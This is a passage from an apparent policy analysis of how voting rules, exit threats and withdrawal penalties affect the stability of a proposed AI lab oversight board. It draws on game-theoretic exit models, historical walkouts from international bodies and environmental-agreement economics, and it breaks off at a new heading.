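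It also depends heavily on knowing who would really leave. Suppose an expert breaks ties, and one lab falsely claims that it would leave over any test longer than 7 days. Seven days then seems to be the only period that would keep all eleven members, so it wins. The lab's false threat overrides the other ten members, a worse result than the lab could cause under the median.

Plurality voting and the Borda count fail consistency even when adapted in the same way. Bergantiños and colleagues give an example with six members in which the Borda count selects y₄, an outcome without member 6. It beats y₁, which has the same five members, by 794 points to 789. When only those five members' rankings are counted, y₁ wins by 398 to 397. If one eligible combination beats every other in a head-to-head vote (a Condorcet winner), choosing it is stable, consistent and efficient.

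### Voting first and leaving afterwards

In real bodies, members usually vote first and then decide whether to stay. *On exiting after voting* (Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues, 2003) models this as a two-stage game. Members care who else remains, so one departure can cause another.

Suppose weight inspection has passed. Belonging to the board is worth 4 points to a lab, plus 3 for each other lab that is still a member, because a lab minds a rule less when its rivals follow it too. Inspection subtracts a different number of points for each of the four labs.

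| Lab | Cost of inspection | Labs still in when it decides to leave | Value of belonging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 4 | 13 |
| B | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Lab A is the only lab that would leave if all the others stayed. Its departure makes lab B leave, which makes lab C leave, and then lab D. A small concession to lab B could stop this. If B lost 9 points from inspection instead of 11, it would stay after A left, and so would C and D.

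Berga and colleagues define the "exit set" as the members who would leave even if everyone else stayed, plus those who would leave once the first group had gone, and so on. They prove that if members always prefer a larger body, everyone in the exit set leaves in every equilibrium (a situation in which no member would gain by changing its own decision). There is always an equilibrium in which nobody else leaves.

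Simultaneous decisions can lead to worse equilibria. Suppose lab B loses 9 points from inspection. If labs B, C and D each expect the others to leave, each expects to gain 4 points by staying alone but lose more than that, so all three leave, although they would be better off staying together. Berga and colleagues call this a panic equilibrium. It can't happen if members decide one after another in public and reason correctly about what the others will do, because then only the exit set leaves, whatever the order. This is a good reason for a board to avoid secret resignations that all take effect on the same day.

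The order in which members decide whether to leave can matter when some want others gone. In one of the paper's examples, one member will stay only if a certain colleague does, and the colleague will stay only if that member leaves. If the member decides first, it leaves and the colleague stays, but if the colleague decides first, both leave. When such members decide simultaneously, there may be no equilibrium.

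Members may also vote differently when they foresee departures. A regulator who wants inspection might vote against it to keep the labs on the board. In 2007, Berga and colleagues studied this kind of voting in bodies that decide each measure separately. They call a measure "extremely bad" for a member if the member would leave over it even when everything else went well, and "mildly bad" if it never affects the member's decision to stay. Their result assumes that every measure a member dislikes is one or the other, that members like having more colleagues, and that nobody has a veto. Under these conditions, the voting game has an equilibrium in which no member casts a vote when another vote would never do worse and would sometimes do better.

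With preferences of this kind, one departure can make further strict measures more attractive. Suppose the regulators favour both inspection and publication, but lab A finds both extremely bad and the regulators would hold back on publication to keep it. If inspection passes anyway and A leaves, they no longer have that reason to hold back. If a lab resigns in protest, the board may therefore soon pass other rules the lab had opposed.

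The equilibrium can disappear if a member would stay if either of two measures passed but leave if both did. In the 2007 paper's example, any of four members can pass a measure alone. Member 1 wants the first measure, and once it passes, member 2 wants to add the second. Passing both would make member 4 leave, and member 1 values member 4 highly, so member 1 stops supporting the first. Member 2 then stops supporting the second to keep member 3, member 1 wants the first again, and the cycle repeats. The same could happen on a real board if a member would tolerate each of several rules but not all of them together.

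Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues (2008), in *On two basic properties of equilibria of voting with exit*, proved that if members always prefer a larger body, every equilibrium is internally and externally stable, whatever the voting procedure. Majority rule can therefore produce stable results, which seems to soften the 2004 theorem, but a board that all four labs have left can also be stable if none of them would return alone. Members reach these equilibria by predicting one another's votes and departures rather than simply voting honestly. If members don't always prefer a larger body, stability can fail. In the paper's counterexample, one member leaves partly because of a disliked colleague, the colleague then leaves too, and the first member would like to come back.

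### Splitting in two

Leaving may also mean starting a rival body. *Democratic Forking* (Abramowitz, Elkind and colleagues, 2021) studies groups that can divide between two options. The term "forking" comes from software, where developers who disagree can copy a project and continue separately. Bitcoin had split this way seven times by the time the paper was written.

Each member cares which option its part of the group adopts and how large that part is, and always prefers a larger one. A split is stable if no set of members would all gain by moving together. This is a stricter test than in the exit models, where each member decides individually whether to leave.

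Suppose ten AI developers all follow a strict testing standard. Three would switch to a lighter one if all three could go together. Two more would switch only if the strict group had already shrunk to seven and their move would bring the lighter group to at least five. The other five would always stay with the strict standard. Abramowitz and colleagues' method starts with everyone on one side and repeatedly moves the largest set of members who would gain by going together. The first three move, then the next two, and the process stops with five developers under each standard.

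With two options, the method always finds a stable split in at most as many rounds as there are members, because as more members move, those who have already moved have even less reason to go back. Smaus (2024), in *Proving the Existence of Stable Assignments in Democratic Forking Using Isabelle/HOL*, confirmed this with a computer-checked proof. Smaus argues that the original paper treated this step as obvious when it isn't. The reasoning fails with three or more options, where a stable split doesn't always exist.

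There can also be several stable splits. In one example with four members, everyone can settle on the first option, everyone can settle on the second, or they can divide two and two. Abramowitz and colleagues prove that no method is strategy-proof in such cases. Their own method is strategy-proof when only one split is stable. If a board runs it once from each side and gets the same split both times, that split is the only stable one.

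Members can show that they would leave without organising a walkout. The board can ask each one how many others would have to leave with it, then work out whether a large enough group exists. An unhappy minority could then win concessions before anyone left. Splitting can work for programmers, since two groups can each use their own version of a program. It is a drawback in AI oversight because, if five developers leave to follow a lighter standard, the public still faces the risks from their models.

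### Leavers who still care

The exit models assume that a member who leaves no longer cares what the body does, and the forking model assumes that members don't care what the other group does. This is reasonable for neighbours who share a swimming pool, one of the examples in the 2007 paper, but much less so for a lab whose competitors are still members. If the board requires 90 days of testing, a lab outside can release immediately and gain a three-month advantage over every rival that stayed. It would prefer the board to choose 90 days, although it wanted 7 days while it was a member. A regulator that resigned would also still care about the risk to the public.

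The assumption also fails in the opposite case, where the law requires every developer to pass the board's tests. A lab that resigns still has to follow the rules, so it would care if the remaining members chose 90 days.

Even under the unanimous rule, a body can lose members if those who leave still care about what it decides. Suppose a testing requirement is worth 2 points to each of four labs if it applies to all of them, and 5 points to a lab that leaves while it still applies to the other three, counting the loss of its seat. Every lab likes the requirement, so it passes unanimously. Each lab would then rather leave, so internal stability fails although no lab had to accept a measure it opposed. If all four leave, the requirement applies to no lab.

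The 2017 theorem's result gets worse without the assumption that each member is indifferent among all outcomes that exclude it. That indifference keeps the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from applying directly. The eleven-seat board has 2¹¹ possible membership lists and three testing periods, or 6,144 combinations. If members can rank all of these freely, a strategy-proof rule under which every combination can win must have a single dictator. If the dictator were a lab that wanted to leave, it could leave and also impose 90 days of testing on its rivals, instead of passing the choice to the next member.

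The 2018 result fails as well. Bergantiños and colleagues give an example in which five members agree that only members 1, 2 and 3 should remain. Members 1 and 2 want outcome x, while members 3, 4 and 5 want y. Outcome y wins by 3 to 2, but after members 4 and 5 leave, the remaining three prefer x by 2 to 1.

The same thing could happen with the median. Suppose two of the four labs plan to leave and vote for 90 days because they want their rivals to face long tests. The eleven votes are now two for 7 days, three for 30 and six for 90, so the median rises from 30 to 90. The two labs then leave. They haven't misreported what they want, but the rule they helped to choose applies only to others. If the nine remaining members vote again, the median returns to 30 days, so a board could protect itself by reopening recent decisions after a member leaves.

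Some restriction on preferences might still allow a better rule, since labs outside the board probably don't rank 6,144 combinations at random. Bergantiños and colleagues suggest that later work study members who have one fixed ranking of the outcomes and another of their colleagues, and who judge combinations consistently with both. A lab that wants 7 days while it is a member and 90 days once it has left wouldn't fit, because its ranking of the outcomes depends on whether it has to follow them.

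## What happened when members walked out of shared bodies

In the exit models, members leave to escape a body's decisions. Many members who have actually walked out wanted to change the body instead. Some boycotted meetings but kept their membership, as the Soviet Union did in 1950 and France did in 1965. The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977, and large American banks began leaving a climate alliance in late 2024.

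### France's empty chair

The treaty creating the European Economic Community took effect on 1 January 1958. At first, each of the six members could block many important decisions in the Council of Ministers. According to Deschamps, in *More than ‘honest brokers’?*, the treaty postponed majority voting until 1 January 1966. After that date, a proposal from the European Commission would need only 12 of the 17 votes, and the five members other than France had 13.

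President Charles de Gaulle opposed the move from unanimity to majority voting, due in January 1966. CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* (2013) says that he also opposed a plan to give the Commission and the European Parliament more power over the budget. France boycotted Community meetings in Brussels from 30 June 1965. The other five members refused to rewrite the treaty, but they could do little without France while decisions still required unanimity. From January they could legally have outvoted France in its absence, but doing so might have driven it out of the Community altogether.

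The six governments settled the dispute in Luxembourg on 29 January 1966. They agreed that when a majority could decide a question but a member's "very important interests" were at stake, they would try for a reasonable time to find a solution everyone could accept. France added that the discussion had to continue until all six agreed. The others did not accept this, and the text records the disagreement. In an answer printed in Hansard (1974), the British minister Roy Hattersley called the compromise a practical understanding that changed no article of the treaties.

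France formally gained very little, because majority voting began on schedule. Until the 1980s, however, governments generally avoided outvoting a member that claimed a vital interest, which gave France most of what it wanted on voting. On the budget it won only a delay, and the Parliament gained some powers in 1970. *Spanning the River*, a study of the crisis, treats the compromise as the origin of Europe's political order and rejects the usual view that it began a long blockade. The two views are partly compatible, because the Community might have achieved less if France had left than it did by voting rarely.

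France benefited from using its veto in the last six months before the veto was due to expire. A charter that starts with unanimity and switches to majority voting on a fixed date risks a similar crisis just before the switch. The wording also helped France, because nobody had to prove that an interest was "very important". A lab on the eleven-seat board could likewise claim that any rule it disliked affected a very important interest.

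### The Soviet boycott of the Security Council

The Soviet Union also had a veto, but lost by staying away from the UN Security Council in 1950. The Council then had 11 members, and a substantive decision needed seven votes, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. The Nationalist government still held China's permanent seat after losing the mainland to the Communists, and the Soviet Union wanted the Council to remove the Nationalist delegate.

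When the Council refused in January 1950, the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, walked out, and the other members continued without him. Malik declared that the Soviet Union would not be bound by any decision made while the Nationalist delegate remained, according to *Soviets boycott United Nations Security Council*.

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The same day, the UN Security Council called on it to withdraw in *Security Council resolution 82 (1950)*, which passed by nine votes to none with one abstention. Two days later, the Council recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. That recommendation, *Security Council resolution 83 (1950)*, passed by seven votes to one, with Yugoslavia against. Egypt, India and the Soviet Union did not vote.

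The Security Council resolution on the Korean War needed seven votes and got exactly seven, including one from the Nationalist Chinese delegate. The Soviet Union could have vetoed it, but was boycotting the Council to protest that delegate's right to vote.

The outcome also depended on how the Council interpreted its own rules. The Soviet Union argued that an absent permanent member had not concurred, which is a fair reading of the words. But the members who were present decided that an absence did not block a decision. An oversight body that gives anyone a veto should therefore specify whether an absent member can still exercise it.

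Malik returned in August, when the Soviet Union was due to hold the presidency, as Time reported. On 30 November the Soviet Union vetoed a draft on Korea that nine members supported, according to the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1950*. The veto was less useful by then, because the majority could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In its resolution of 1 February 1951, the Assembly cited the permanent members' lack of unanimity as a reason for acting on China's intervention in Korea, according to the United Nations record. Communist China did not get the seat until 1971.

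### The United States and the International Labour Organization

The United States had no veto in the International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments have half the votes and employers and workers have a quarter each. The Spectator (1978) described Eastern bloc and Arab members as using the growing influence of developing countries to outvote the Western democracies that provided most of the money. The magazine listed four American complaints:

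- The ILO applied unequal standards to its members.
- It condemned countries without proper evidence.
- Many worker and employer delegates were no longer independent of their governments.
- Debates on labour kept turning to unrelated political disputes.

The complaints about unequal standards and missing evidence centred on the ILO's treatment of Israel. In November 1975 the United States gave two years' notice and said it would leave unless the ILO took corrective measures. President Carter (1977), in *International Labor Organization Statement on the Termination of U.S. Membership*, said the ILO had not done so but that the United States remained ready to return. The United States left on 6 November 1977. The withdrawal cost the ILO $42.3 million, according to Beigbeder (1979) in *The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labour Organisation*.

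In February 1980, President Carter announced that the United States would rejoin the International Labor Organization (ILO). His *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization* credited a majority of members with strengthening the independence of employer and worker delegates, investigating human rights in countries including the Soviet Union, and reducing political disputes. JTA's *U.S. Rejoins the ILO* adds that the 1979 conference had rejected an anti-Israel resolution proposed by Arab members, which an ILO spokesman said had helped.

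The United States therefore got much of what it had asked for, but only after it left. Two years of threats had not been enough. Members changed how they behaved while the number of votes each held stayed the same, so a later majority could have reversed the changes.

Carter's account is not ideal evidence, because a president who wants to rejoin needs to show that something has improved. But the Christian Science Monitor's *US decides to rejoin world labor organization* reports that a Cabinet-level committee with union and industry representatives had also found the ILO more moderate. We still can't tell from the record how much of the change came from the lost money and how much would have happened anyway.

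### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is the closest of the four cases to the self-regulatory body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned, because its members were companies and joined voluntarily. It started in 2021 with UN backing, and its members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Members voted on its rules, but a bank that disliked them could leave. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

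The six largest US banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. According to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap*, banks feared lawsuits, and departures accelerated after President Trump took office. ESG Dive reports that banks in Canada and elsewhere then left too.

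In April 2025, the remaining members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance dropped the requirement to align lending with a 1.5°C limit on global warming. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) describes new guidance that gave banks more flexibility. This did little for banks whose problem was membership itself, and more large banks left over the summer, including HSBC, Barclays and UBS. In August the alliance asked its members to vote on its future, and it closed on 3 October. Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reports that the remaining banks endorsed ending the membership-based alliance, while its guidance stayed publicly available.

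The American banks probably left to escape a legal and political risk rather than to bargain, and leaving removed that risk immediately. The alliance had nothing to offer them in return for staying, whereas the ILO could change the conduct that the United States complained about. A voluntary AI body would have the same difficulty keeping members if a government turned against it, or if someone alleged that labs were colluding when they agreed to delay their models.

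The closure was probably partly a chain reaction like the one in the exit models, in which each departure makes staying less attractive. As banks left, those that stayed had fewer others to share the criticism with. But many banks faced the same political pressure at the same time and might have left whatever the others did.

A similar group for investment firms survived by dropping the requirement it was set up to impose. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. That October, it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

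### How often leaving brings change

Four cases are too few to show how often walkouts succeed. The best statistics come from the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, who compiled a record of departures from international organisations going back to 1914. They searched news databases, checked organisations' archives and other sources, and combined statistical tests with case studies. They report their results at length in a book, and *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) is a summary they wrote for its publisher.

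In the policy brief *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 488 exits up to 2022 in data covering 198 countries and 534 organisations. Of these exits, 387 were withdrawals and the rest were suspensions by other members. Withdrawals average three or four a year worldwide, and the number has not been rising.

The data cover only organisations with a founding treaty, at least three member states and a secretariat. They therefore include only one of the four cases above, the American departure from the ILO. France and the Soviet Union never left, and the banking alliance had no member states. A body made up of AI companies wouldn't qualify either, so the figures are a rough guide to what might happen in one.

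Governments are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have diverged from those of other members, or when they are losing power relative to those members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain the second pattern by arguing that a declining country expects to have less bargaining power later, so it makes its demands now, while a rising country can wait. If labs behave the same way, the lab most likely to walk out is one that wants different rules from everyone else and is starting to fall behind.

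*Exiting an international organization* (Good Authority, 2026), the two researchers' most recent article, reports that about two thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change. Neither the article nor the brief gives a success rate for these attempts. According to the article, exits sometimes prompt reforms, but deep change rarely follows from exit alone. About half of the countries that withdrew later returned, sometimes because the organisation had changed and sometimes because their own government had.

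Members threaten to leave much more often than they actually leave. According to the brief, by some calculations countries do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats. This figure doesn't show whether threats work. If 20 members threaten to leave and two do, the other 18 may have stayed because they got what they wanted, or they may have been bluffing and got nothing.

The figure may also depend on what researchers count. In another dataset, Tverskoi and a colleague found more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits in 73 regional organisations between 1945 and 2022. Some of those exits may have come without a threat, but the ratio is far below ten threats per exit. Their *Between Crisis and Revival* finds that when regional organisations change after threats and exits, the changes often strengthen them.

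### Which members got what they wanted

The clearest success in the brief is the United States' 2018 announcement that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the charges for delivering foreign mail. The United States wanted to pay less, particularly for mail from China. The other members agreed to new terms, and it cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. The demand was narrow, the other members could meet it with money, and an international postal system without the United States would have been much less useful.

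President Trump's threat to leave NATO is harder to judge. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that allies increased defence spending faster afterwards, but those allies had already promised in 2014 to spend more, and Russia had given them other reasons to do so. *To Exit or Remain?* (2021), from the Japanese foreign-policy institute JIIA, argues that the Trump administration's threats were generally ineffective because Europe, Canada and Japan shared some of the American complaints but preferred gradual reform from within, and China was ready to fill any vacant leadership role. On this view, a threat to leave works only if other members would follow and nobody could replace the member that left.

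Around 1959, Japan and Britain threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission over whaling quotas, and withdrew their threats when the commission adjusted its policies. In 2018, after years of failed negotiations over the ban on commercial whaling, Japan announced that it would leave. The commission could adjust a quota slightly to satisfy one country, but by 2018 most of the other members opposed commercial whaling altogether. Leaving allowed Japan to resume commercial whaling but did not change the ban.

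For an AI body, a dispute over whether testing should last 30 or 90 days resembles the one over the quota, while a dispute over whether outsiders may inspect model weights at all is closer to the one over the ban. A threat to leave is more likely to produce a deal in the testing dispute, which would also give labs a reason to make threats more often when the disagreement is about a number.

A chapter of *Exit from International Organizations* links a country's withdrawal to worse political risk ratings, fewer treaties with other countries and a lower chance of election to the Security Council. Direct material losses were small on average, partly because countries tend to leave when they expect to lose little.

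### Whether the body survives

A board that loses a member may worry more about surviving than about the leaver's demands. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examined 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014 to test whether withdrawals made them more likely to die. Of these, 136 died, meaning that they fell below three members, closed their secretariat or went ten years without a full meeting.

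They used a Cox model, which estimates how much an event multiplies an organisation's risk of death in a given year. A coefficient of β means the risk is e^β times as high. The main results control for the organisation's region, purpose and size, among other things.

| Who announced a withdrawal the year before | Coefficient (standard error) | Risk of death multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 0.455 (0.711) | 1.6, but not statistically significant |
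| A founding member | 1.664 (0.669) | 5.3 |
| An economically powerful member | −36.989 (0.288) | Practically zero |

The result for founders is worrying for a body like the planned Standards Authority, whose three largest members would all be founders. But the estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with anything from about 1.4 to 20 times the usual risk. Some founders also left because the organisation was already failing. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982 and it ended in 1990, but new technology and oversupply had made it almost impossible for the council to support the price of tin.

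The last row gives very little support to the researchers' view that a powerful member's departure can help a body survive, through reform or greater unity among those who stay. A coefficient of −37 almost certainly means that no organisation in the data died in the year after such a departure, so the model cannot estimate the effect. Only about 0.7 percent of organisations die in any given year. Even if withdrawals by powerful members made no difference, there would be about an even chance of seeing no deaths in the year after 100 of them.

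Over a longer period, five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member ceased to exist, compared with about a quarter of all organisations. But organisations that attract large economies are probably sturdier to begin with. The study also finds that organisations lasted longer when the member that left came back, but this is hard to interpret because a country can only return to an organisation that still exists.

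The case histories are more informative, and they vary a great deal.

| | Leaver came back | Leaver stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| **Body reformed** | The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s and returned in 2003 after budget reforms | The United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, and other members supported the reformed body |
| **Body did not reform** | South Africa rejoined the UN's food agency in 1993, as apartheid was ending | Australia left the bauxite producers' association in the early 1990s, and the association later dissolved |

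The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left. It cut staff and reorganised. Britain and Germany stayed because of these reforms, and Denmark promised extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries, including Denmark, had left by 2017, though the organisation still exists.

All of these figures come from members that chose to leave, which are not a random sample. If a body gives way to the members it needs most, those members will rarely need to leave. Those that do leave will more often be members it can manage without, or members whose demands the rest can't accept. The United States, for example, has announced departures from many small bodies while staying in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. The average departure may therefore look fairly harmless, even though losing an indispensable member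 would be disastrous. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge this kind of selection.

### Refusing to join AI commitments

There have been few shared AI bodies for members to leave, but two members left the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum that large technology companies founded in 2016. The Chinese company Baidu left in 2020, citing the membership fee. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned later that year because it saw no sign that the forum had changed how its corporate members behaved. The Partnership could not bind its members, so leaving did not release either of them from any rules.

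Companies and governments have more often refused to join than walked out. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and the EU did not rewrite it for Meta. Meta must still meet its legal duties under the Act, though it does not have to use the code's methods to do so.

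The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call of November 2026, a declaration on AI safety and security by a group of governments and companies. Staying out was easier here because the declaration was not legally binding. It is also harder to interpret than leaving, because a member that leaves usually says what it wants changed, as the United States did at the ILO. A government or company that never signs may object to a single clause, to the other signatories or to the whole idea.

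Refusing to join also affects the body differently from walking out. A lab that never joined has no vote or contribution to bargain with, but it can offer to join. The member labs may agree more easily without it and may even adopt stricter rules, but those rules won't cover its models unless a government makes them compulsory.

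## Exit terms that make withdrawal unprofitable

A lab considering resignation compares what it gets as a member with what it could get outside. The voting rule is only part of that comparison. Even a body that uses the unanimous rule, which the exit theorems single out, can lose members if they would gain from leaving while its rules still bind their rivals. Charter writers therefore also have to decide what members get if they leave. Economists have studied this problem most closely for environmental treaties, which no court can force a country to sign.

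### Why large agreements shrink

*International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997) reviews two-stage models. Each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then act as one, and the others act alone. An agreement is profitable if every signatory does better than it would with no agreement. It is stable if no signatory would gain by leaving while the others stay, and no outsider would gain by joining. Many profitable agreements are unstable because a country that leaves still benefits from the cleaner air.

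*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a numerical example with five countries that works equally well for five AI developers. Suppose each developer that runs long tests gives each of the five developers, including itself, 3 points, because fewer accidents mean less public anger at the industry, but loses 4 points because of the delay. If z developers test, each of them gets 3z − 4 points and each of the others gets 3z.

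| Members of the agreement | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | – |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

When all five developers are members, one can raise its score from 11 to 12 by leaving. A second can then go from 8 to 9, and a third from 5 to 6. The last two stay because if one left, the other would lose a point by testing, so it would stop and everyone would get nothing. The five developers end up with 22 points in total, instead of the 55 they would have had if all had stayed.

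In examples like this, where testing costs c and each tester gives everyone d, the agreement settles at the smallest whole number of members above c/d. Barrett concludes from this that agreements are largest where they achieve least. If testing cost 149 points and gave everyone 1, an agreement among 150 countries would gain each of them only 1 point. It would hold together because, after one departure, the other 149 would only break even and might as well stop testing.

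Other economists are more optimistic. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the "small stable coalitions" of these models with the rival view that all countries can stay together. The two sides disagree largely about what a leaver expects to happen next. According to Carraro and Siniscalco, the optimists assume that one departure brings down the whole agreement. In the example, a leaver would then get 0 points instead of 11, so no developer would leave. Barrett's models don't allow that threat, because the four remaining developers would get 8 points each by carrying on and nothing by giving up.

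The pessimistic result also depends on the payoffs and on how far members cooperate. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that membership can start small and grow large if signatories cooperate only partly. It also finds a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lasting and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

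### Paying for something everyone can use

The same problem affects how a body raises money. Suppose two labs pay for research on how to test models, and anyone can read the results. Lab 1 has 3 units of money and lab 2 has 4. If the total research is y, lab 1 values it at 2 ln y and lab 2 at 3 ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (Saijo and Yamato, 2009) works through a case with these numbers.

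If both join an efficient scheme that charges each according to its benefit from a little more research, they pay 2 and 3. If one stays out, the other pays the same as before and the absentee reads the results for free.

| | Takes part | Stays out while the other takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | 1 + 2 ln 5 ≈ 4.22 | 3 + 2 ln 3 ≈ 5.20 |
| Lab 2 | 1 + 3 ln 5 ≈ 5.83 | 4 + 3 ln 2 ≈ 6.08 |

Both labs would rather stay out. Saijo and Yamato prove that every efficient scheme of this type, known as a Lindahl mechanism, fails in the same way for some preferences, and so does asking for donations. As the group grows, the cases in which everyone wants to take part become rarer and eventually disappear. They also prove that, with three or more members and across a wide enough range of preferences, no feasible scheme makes everyone want to take part if a newcomer's arrival never leads the existing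 members to pay more in total.

An efficient fee formula may be a poor choice. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* (Wakayama and Yamato, 2019) finds that each person is more likely to take part when contributions are voluntary than under an efficient scheme.

A member's choice also depends on what it expects others to do. In *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008), a member stays out if it expects only a few others to do so, but takes part if it expects many to stay out, since little would get done without it. Departures then make the remaining members more willing to stay. For labs that worry mainly about competitors, departures probably make the remaining members less willing to stay.

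### A cascade that stops halfway

Suppose the eleven-seat board requires 30 days of testing per model and the four labs want 7, so the rule adds 23 days. If no other lab has left, lab A would tolerate up to 20 extra days before leaving, B 30, C 60 and D 100. Each departure lowers every remaining lab's limit by 10 days, because one more rival can release early.

Lab A leaves first because 23 is more than 20. Lab B's limit falls from 30 to 20, so it leaves too. Lab C's limit is now 40 and lab D's is 80, so both stay. The nine remaining members still have a median of 30 days, but the rule now covers only two labs.

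The board could prevent this by making labs worse off if they leave. If leaving is as bad for a lab as 5 more days of testing per model, lab A's limit rises from 20 extra days to 25 and all four labs stay. The board could instead cut the rule to 27 days, which is 20 more than the labs want and just within lab A's original limit. Lab A's credible threat to leave would then shorten the test by 3 days for all four labs.

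| Testing rule | Labs that stay if leaving is free | Leaving cost that keeps all four |
|---|---|---|
| 27 days | A, B, C, D | None |
| 30 days | C, D | 3 days |
| 60 days | D | 33 days |
| 90 days | None | 63 days |

An exit penalty of 5 days is enough to keep members on the board under the 30-day rule, but not under a 60-day or 90-day rule. The charter's drafters would need to consider the strictest rule the board might adopt, not just the current one.

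The penalty for leaving also has to recur. Lab A gains the equivalent of 3 days on every model it releases outside the board, so its gains would exceed a single fee worth 5 days by the second model. Losing access to a market or a shared testing facility continues for as long as the lab stays out.

Concessions have a different weakness in that they reward false threats. If lab A convinced the others that it would tolerate only 10 extra days, it could get the rule down to 17. The board could instead keep the 30-day rule and give lab A something worth 3 days, such as priority at the testing facility. That would concede less, but the other labs would soon claim that their limits were also below 23. Carraro (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, finds that such transfers can enlarge an agreement, even to include every country, but only with some commitment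 to cooperate. Otherwise the members that pay may leave.

### Compulsory membership

US law makes it nearly impossible for a brokerage firm to gain by leaving FINRA. A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is in practice the only one it can join. A firm can resign, but it then has to give up that business.

A similar law for frontier labs would end the cascade whatever the testing period, unless a lab preferred to close. But Congress would have to pass it. Fortune notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission is the only US agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has no such law supporting it.

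Forcing labs to stay on the board would also move some of the conflict elsewhere. A lab could still lobby the legislature to weaken the law, which may be easier than persuading seven experts and regulators. It could also train and release models abroad, unless the law covered foreign models too.

Governments are much harder to compel than companies. Barrett points out that no international norm requires a state to join an agreement, even if states feel bound to respect the ones they sign. If the regulators' seats belong to several countries, no authority can stop one of those countries from recalling its regulator. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with past arms control and judges that conditions for coordination are worse for AI on most of eight dimensions. The comparison is qualitative, but the difficulty seems real, since a state that fears falling behind has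 a strong reason to leave.

### Market access

A government can make membership optional for labs and still require their models to pass the tests, as in the later phase of the Hassabis scheme. That requirement could apply to any model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights are public.

Requiring models to pass tests before release is better suited to public safety than a rule about membership, because the board's main concern is whether dangerous models get tested. But the requirement doesn't cover a model that a lab uses only internally, for example to speed up its own research. And once somebody publishes a model's weights abroad, Americans can download them whether or not the model has passed.

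The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They might set up their own tests, and a lab could then release first in the market with the lightest tests.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, used market access much more successfully. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, which reduced the gain from staying out and gave producers less reason to move to those countries. Barrett notes that the Kyoto climate treaty had no comparable way to deter free riding.

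Such a threat works only if members would carry it out. Carraro and Siniscalco observe that sanctions can hurt the countries that impose them, so some members may refuse. If thousands of American hospitals and companies relied on lab A's models, the US government might hesitate to ban the lab's next model just because it had left a board.

A private body can achieve something similar without a ban. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, notes that insurers often belong to standard-setting organisations and sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet the standards. An AI body could issue certificates and hope that insurers and large customers demand them. Their demands would put more pressure on a small lab than on Google, which could probably bear much of the risk itself.

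Carraro and Siniscalco describe a more general version of this idea, called issue linkage. Members tie an agreement that benefits everybody to another, such as one on shared research, whose benefits they can keep to themselves. A lab that left would still benefit from a safer industry, but would lose access to joint work on security or early warnings about attacks. But an exclusive benefit may be worth less when more members share it. In one of the models Carraro and Siniscalco describe, members do best by turning away countries that would like to join. A lab with a valuable certificate may likewise prefer its rivals not to have one. This resembles the complaint about a cartel made by Cohere's Aidan Gomez.

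### Terms for outsiders

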